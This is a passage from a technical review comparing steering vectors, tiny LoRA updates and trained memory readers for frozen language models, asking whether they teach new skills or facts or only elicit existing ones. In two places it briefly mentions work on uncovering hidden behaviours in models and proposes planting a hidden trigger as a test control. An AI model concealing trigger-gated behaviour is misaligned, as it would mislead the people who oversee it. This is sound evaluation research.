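| LoReFT, an input-dependent change to the activations | 0.701 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
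| Difference between average activations | 0.297 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Vector trained only to make the 72 answers more probable | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

The last three methods insert a fixed vector at the same layer and differ only in how they find it. The best of them matched LoRA at layer 10 of the small model, while the worst hardly worked anywhere. The worst method's low score therefore doesn't show what insertion can do, because a much better vector existed at the same layer.

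The comparison with fine-tuning isn't entirely even. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried every inserted vector at 14 strengths and used half of the test instructions to pick the best one. The fine-tuned models had no such adjustment. However, each vector acted at only one layer.

AxBench is a good test of control, but it can't test whether a method teaches new concepts. Its concepts came from labels for features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma's activations, so the models already represented most of them in some form. The written prompt also had the highest average score, without any training of the model.

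### Mathematics with very few trained numbers

Reasoning looks like a better test, because solving a problem takes more than adopting a style. In Sinii and colleagues' first study, training one fixed vector per layer sometimes matched or beat full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent with either method. On the harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.4 per cent with vectors and 44.5 with full fine-tuning, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.1 with vectors and 27.4 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters, so when it does worse, the likely reason is how the model was trained, and Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of settings.

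Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes weights, but in a very restricted way:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here V, Σ and U hold the two leading input directions, strengths and output directions from the singular value decomposition of W. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share. The update reads and writes only along directions that are already strongest in W, so it can't create a reader for a direction that W doesn't already read.

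With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 it reached 95. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 and 84 per cent with the same numbers of parameters. Over six sets of mathematics problems, Morris and colleagues report these averages:

| Trained numbers | Average score |
|---|---|
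| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers recovered about two thirds of the improvement, and 196 recovered 87 per cent. The GSM8K gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because the change in set-up alone raised the untrained model's score by 12 points, from 76 to 88.2 in the second set of tests.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The small size of the update doesn't prove this, since a new operation can require very little information, as the XOR network showed. The random matrices are better evidence, because a random choice of 13 directions is unlikely to include one that supplies a missing procedure but could easily include one that makes the model write longer or more careful answers.

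Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, provide even stronger evidence for elicitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems with a version of TinyLoRA that had only four trained numbers. They then tested it in two ways, either drawing each token at random according to its probability or always taking the most probable one:

| Test | Random draw, before | Random draw, after | Most probable token, before | Most probable token, after |
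|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.9% | 73.3% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| MATH-500 | 43.5% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 63.9% |

Training improved the randomly drawn answers by about 8 points but did not improve the others. The untrained model could already solve more problems than the trained model solved when its answers were randomly drawn, so training mainly made the model more consistent.

These large gains from tiny updates occur mostly in Qwen models. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four numbers, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B improved by at most 1.9 points on the two tests. A rank-32 LoRA raised the GSM8K scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points, with the most probable token chosen at each step. Sinii and colleagues' fixed vectors brought the same Llama model to 70.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 76.5 per cent for full fine-tuning, so insertion could produce most of the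 improvement in Llama. Kulkarni and colleagues' few random directions had therefore probably missed the useful ones, which is a simpler explanation for LoRA's larger gains than that it taught the models something new.

In their later study, Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the improvement it got from its own vectors. This suggests the vectors rely on something the two models share from pretraining. But transfer was often much weaker, and vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse.

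### What a tie means

If a tiny insertion matches full training on new problems, the task probably didn't need new readers, because the model already had the necessary machinery and training mostly brought it out. Some researchers now use small updates to bring out what is already in a model, including Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

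This reasoning works best when the insertion is too small to contain the answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for a related reason, which is that a smaller update gives a tighter mathematical limit on how far performance on new problems can fall below performance in training. The reasoning doesn't apply to facts, because a single vector can hold hundreds of random words. If a vector and a LoRA both enabled a model to recite ten invented phone numbers, the numbers would still be new to the model.

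When insertion and weight training tie, we also can't tell whether the model already used the skill or had a circuit for it that it had never used, like the dormant one in the second XOR network. A worse result for insertion is just as ambiguous, because the search for the vector may have been poor, as with the weakest method in AxBench.

Most benchmarks can't show whether a method taught a model something new, because they test styles, common knowledge or school mathematics, all of which pretraining covers. Harder problems don't necessarily help. *RealControlBench* (2026) computes steering vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems and tests them on other MATH-500 problems and on competition problems. This tests whether a vector's effect transfers, but not whether the model lacked the skill before.

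### What a deciding test would need

A benchmark to decide which method can teach a model something new would have to start with something the model demonstrably lacks. This is easy for facts, because researchers can generate random ones after pretraining ends. For operations, they need a record of the training data or a model they trained themselves. They would also have to try hard to bring out the ability before teaching it, using prompts found by search, worked examples and many attempts per question.

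The test questions should require the model to use what it learned as well as recall it. For instance, a model that has learned invented people's ages could be asked which of two people is older. For a new operation, the test should include longer inputs than those used in training, so that a model can't pass by memorising a table of answers.

Insertion and weight training should get the same data and the same number of trained parameters, with settings tuned separately for each. Fixed vectors and input-dependent shifts should count as different methods, because input-dependent shifts contain trained readers. It also helps to test a prompt and full fine-tuning on the same tasks. If the prompt succeeds, the ability wasn't new. If full fine-tuning fails, the task may be too hard for the model.

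The comparison would also be better if researchers hid the ability in some of the models behind an internal trigger, like the third input of the second XOR network. Insertion should succeed in these models, so if vector training can't find the trigger, its failure in the other models is weak evidence about what a frozen model can learn. Petrov and colleagues' counting test, with equal numbers of trained parameters, meets several of these conditions, but it used a small model and had no hidden trigger to check the search.

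## Systems that train a reader for inserted facts

A frozen model got few usable facts from Sastre and Rosá's token for an invented tower, and they proposed training the model to read such tokens. Several other systems leave the model frozen and train added parts that either translate facts into a form the existing layers can use or read the facts alongside those layers. The test is whether these parts also work on facts they weren't trained on.

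### Four failures in Prometheus Mind

Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, tried to give a frozen Qwen3-4B a memory that lasts between conversations. If a user mentions that her husband Mark is a doctor, the system stores this and looks it up when she asks about his job. Getting the model to say "doctor" proved difficult, and four attempts failed:

- Wind averaged the embeddings of the fact's parts and added the result to the model's activations. The model ignored it.
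- A trained projector converted the embeddings into vectors for the activations. Its training converged, but the vectors had no effect on the output.
- Wind replaced the activations at layer 35 of 36 with fact embeddings. The model got stuck in loops such as "Mark Mark Mark".
- Wind trained the whole injection mechanism end to end. It was right on 100 per cent of the training facts and 0 per cent of the held-out ones.

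Wind argues that a frozen model has learned to process its own kind of activations, so vectors from elsewhere have no effect or make it unstable. This may explain the first three failures. It doesn't explain the fourth, because the model responded correctly to the injected vectors for every training fact, which the injector had evidently memorised. The explanation also isn't a general rule, since frozen models could transcribe Kielian and colleagues' speech vectors, which were far from any word.

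The version that worked adds one key and one value to the attention at layer 35, and only while the model generates the first token of its answer. A small trained network computes the key. The value needs no training:

value = α × (w / |w|) × |h|

Here w is the output layer's vector for the answer token, |h| is the length of the current activations and α is a scaling factor. Moving the final activations along the vector for "doctor" makes that word more probable. This method was right on seven of eight held-out facts. A network trained to produce the values was right on all 68 training facts but none of the eight held-out facts.

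The injection succeeds largely because it supplies the word the model should say. Other small networks interpret the question, and ordinary program code chains the lookups, for example from the user to her husband and from him to his profession. The model only has to build a sentence around the word and doesn't have to reason with the fact. The answer must be a single token, which rules out "New York".

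The complete system answered 94.4 per cent of questions about clean statements correctly, but only 19.4 per cent when the statements had filler words or implied subjects. Its overall score was 57.6 per cent. Most extraction errors came from a classifier that identified the right relation, such as "profession", only 47.3 per cent of the time. These scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the injection works.

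Other failures of this kind may come from too little memory. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, trained six kinds of memory for a frozen GPT-2 and tested them on long conversations. At the smaller memory size, three of them, including a prefix, contributed almost nothing. With ten times the memory, all six helped about equally. The benefit was small, about 8 to 10 points on a measure that counts improved answers but ignores worsened ones, and Jeong trained each version only once.

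### A reader for a table of facts

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, trained a reader inside the attention layers. They store each fact as a name, a property and a value, for example a restaurant, its purpose and a description of that purpose. The system uses a fact in three steps:

1. A ready-made sentence encoder turns the name and property into one vector and the value into another.
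2. Trained linear maps convert these into an attention key and value for each layer of a frozen Llama 3 8B.
3. A trained query matrix in each layer compares the question with the keys of all the stored facts, so that the relevant fact receives the most attention.

The training data came from about 120,000 facts written by GPT, with values unrelated to the names so that Llama couldn't guess them. After training, a user can add a fact by computing its key and value, or change a fact by replacing its key and value. Llama answered questions about held-out facts of the same kind about as well as when the facts were in the prompt.

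This suggests that learning to read a format is separate from learning the facts presented in it. The lasting change to the model is its ability to read the format. It can then take in new facts in that format without further training, much as someone who has learned to read music can play tunes they have never heard.

But a format can be narrow, and the training facts had only three properties: description, objectives and purpose. Facts from Enron's emails had the same properties but very different values, and the answers about them were worse, though still better than without the facts. Wang and colleagues also warn that compressing each value into a fixed-length vector can lose exact names and numbers. Such a reader might miss Biscuit's age, for example.

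Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, tested whether more varied training makes the reader more general. They trained the same kind of reader on 20,000 facts with many different relations, such as causes and results. They then measured how often the correct fact received the most attention in one middle layer, in per cent:

| Source of test facts | KBLaM, 100 facts | Varied training, 100 facts | KBLaM, 10,000 facts | Varied training, 10,000 facts |
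|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 50.9 | 76.4 | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| Scientific papers | 25.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| Web pages | 23.6 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 61.8 |

The last two rows favour the reader with varied training, because Huang and colleagues built those tests with the same method as their training data. The Enron row is more convincing, because KBLaM did worse there even though it had trained on exactly the properties tested. Both readers found the right fact much less often as the collection grew. A reader trained once can use facts inserted after training, but how well it does so depends on the variety of its training and the number of other facts in the collection.

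### Passages that contradict the model

A model can have access to a fact and still answer from what it learned in pretraining. *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with false passages, including one in which petrol engines turn potential energy into nuclear energy. Its measure, knowledge compliance, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the passage's answer.

A passage in the prompt shares one softmax with the question, so strong attention within the question leaves less for the passage. TokenMem gives the passage a separate one. The frozen model first processes the passage on its own, and the system saves the activations from every layer. When the model then works on the question, its activations h after each layer attend to the saved activations m:

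h′ = h + G × CrossAttn(h, m)

This cross-attention reuses the layer's frozen query, key and value matrices. The only new part is the gate, G, a rank-16 matrix that, like a LoRA update, has no effect before training. Each gate transforms what the frozen attention has retrieved from the passage and adds the result to the residual stream. Together, the gates have about 3 to 7 million trained parameters.

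Training has two phases. In the first, the gates learn from 50,000 questions about recent news, each with a passage that contains the answer. The second phase adds false passages on science and medicine and trains the model to follow them. These are the compliance scores on held-out questions from the same two sets, in per cent:

| Model | Science, passage in prompt | Science, TokenMem | Medicine, passage in prompt | Medicine, TokenMem |
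|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 69.0 | 52.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 27.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.9 | 47.5 | 60.7 | 61.8 |

The paper's main comparison, 69 to 70 per cent against 20 to 52, covers only Qwen3-4B. It also favours TokenMem, because Yu and colleagues compressed the passages in the prompt to 64 tokens but allowed TokenMem up to 256.

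The separate softmax was not enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues left out the second phase, which trains on false passages, Qwen3-8B's compliance fell to 2.4 per cent on science and 20.0 per cent on medicine, well below its scores with the passage in the prompt. The second phase therefore made most of the difference, and the prompted models had no such training. A fairer test would train a LoRA to follow false passages in the prompt. Yu and colleagues object that LoRA changes the base model, but a LoRA is as easy to remove as the gates unless someone merges it into the weights.

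The second phase taught the models a general rule, to trust the passage, which they could apply to passages they hadn't trained on. The rule had a drawback, though. With correct passages about news, Qwen3-4B answered 85.3 per cent of questions correctly using TokenMem, compared with 95.4 per cent using the prompt. Transfer to other subjects was also uneven. On ordinary medical questions with correct passages, Llama scored 54.7 per cent with TokenMem, below the 68.8 per cent it scored with no passage.

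### Networks that write weight updates

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a document and produce a LoRA update for a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. During training, one copy of Gemma had the document in its prompt, and another had only the LoRA. The hypernetwork learned to make the second copy answer like the first across a large collection of documents and questions.

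A new document then takes less than a second, whereas training a LoRA on generated questions about one document took more than 100 seconds. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Gemma reached 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

The base weights stay frozen, but a LoRA contains readers, so this isn't strictly insertion. The hypernetwork generates new readers for every document. Its lasting ability is to generate readers that Gemma's other layers can use.

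Other designs put this skill in different places. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the frozen model's own parameters inside the hypernetwork. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers jointly. In *Internalizer* (2026), different base models can share a large part of the hypernetwork, and only thin layers are specific to each model.

Hypernetworks may also give facts something like a standard format. Tarasov and colleagues found no such format in the vectors they trained to store texts. Similarly, *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA updates fine-tuned on different documents were nearly at right angles to one another, while updates written by a hypernetwork were much more alike. Some of that resemblance could come from a component that every document needs, such as one that makes the model answer from its memory. *Internalizer*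 generates a component of this kind separately.

### How hypernetworks scale

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) trained hypernetworks on 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question came with four facts, only one of which was relevant, and the hypernetwork turned these into a rank-4 LoRA for a frozen Qwen2.5 model. Some questions required up to four steps, such as finding the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country. The hypernetwork received only one of the facts needed for these questions, so the rest had to come from the frozen model's weights.

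The test facts did not appear in training. Some came from three subjects that training left out: philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering. The researchers fitted the loss to a power of the frozen model's size, which gives these reductions in loss each time the model doubles in size:

| Test | Hypernetwork | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts, familiar subjects | 14.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
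| Held-out subjects | 12.0% | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| Held-out subjects, reworded questions | 7.1% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Held-out subjects, multiple choice | 11.2% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks generalise better to unfamiliar material as models grow. They base this on how fast loss falls, not on accuracy, and a method can improve faster while still being worse. On familiar subjects, their fitted curves put the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at about 0.61 with a hypernetwork, 0.56 with LoRA and 0.47 with full fine-tuning.

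A larger problem is that the paper contradicts itself about whether the methods had access to the facts during testing. Its introduction describes testing every method without access, but elsewhere it describes a hypernetwork that receives facts when the model answers. If the hypernetwork had no access, the models could answer questions about held-out facts only from prior knowledge or by guessing, and if it did, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning was uneven. Either way, the study can't show which method teaches new facts better.

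Dhankhar and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about new relations. They held out subjects and facts, but a relation such as "place of birth" can occur in many subjects, so the reader may have seen it in training. The frozen models were also already about 4.8 per cent more accurate on the three held-out subjects than on the others. Huang and colleagues tested new relations more directly, and the reader with narrow training did badly.

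Reworded questions were the most persistent difficulty. Doubling the hypernetwork's width reduced the loss on held-out subjects by 6.7 per cent, but by only 2.5 per cent when the questions were reworded. Making it deeper or supplying more facts also helped least with reworded questions. Size is a practical limit too, since the widest hypernetwork had about 2.5 billion parameters, more than the 1.5-billion-parameter model it served.

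### Outside the trained format

Charakorn and colleagues tested their hypernetwork on two kinds of input unlike anything in its training. For the first, they replaced its usual source of activations with a model that can process images, and again trained the hypernetwork only on text. When given photographs, the hypernetwork produced updates that let a text-only Gemma choose the right label out of ten 75 per cent of the time. The image model had already converted the photographs into activations for its own language layers, so the format may have been more familiar to the hypernetwork than it seems.

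In the second test, Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the question and put the document in Gemma's prompt. Inserting a question is closer to inserting an instruction than a fact. Gemma's replies contained 58.7 per cent of the correct answer on average, but only 4.4 per cent of what it wrote was relevant. The researchers find this encouraging. But a model that wasn't given the question could get a similar result by repeating much of the document, and they report no test in which Gemma had only the document.

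A frozen model can also take in new facts from an ordinary prompt, because pretraining has already taught it to read text. Wang and colleagues' invented facts were new to Llama whether they were supplied in the prompt or as keys and values, but only the keys and values required new query matrices. A trained reader was therefore needed because of the facts' format, not their novelty.
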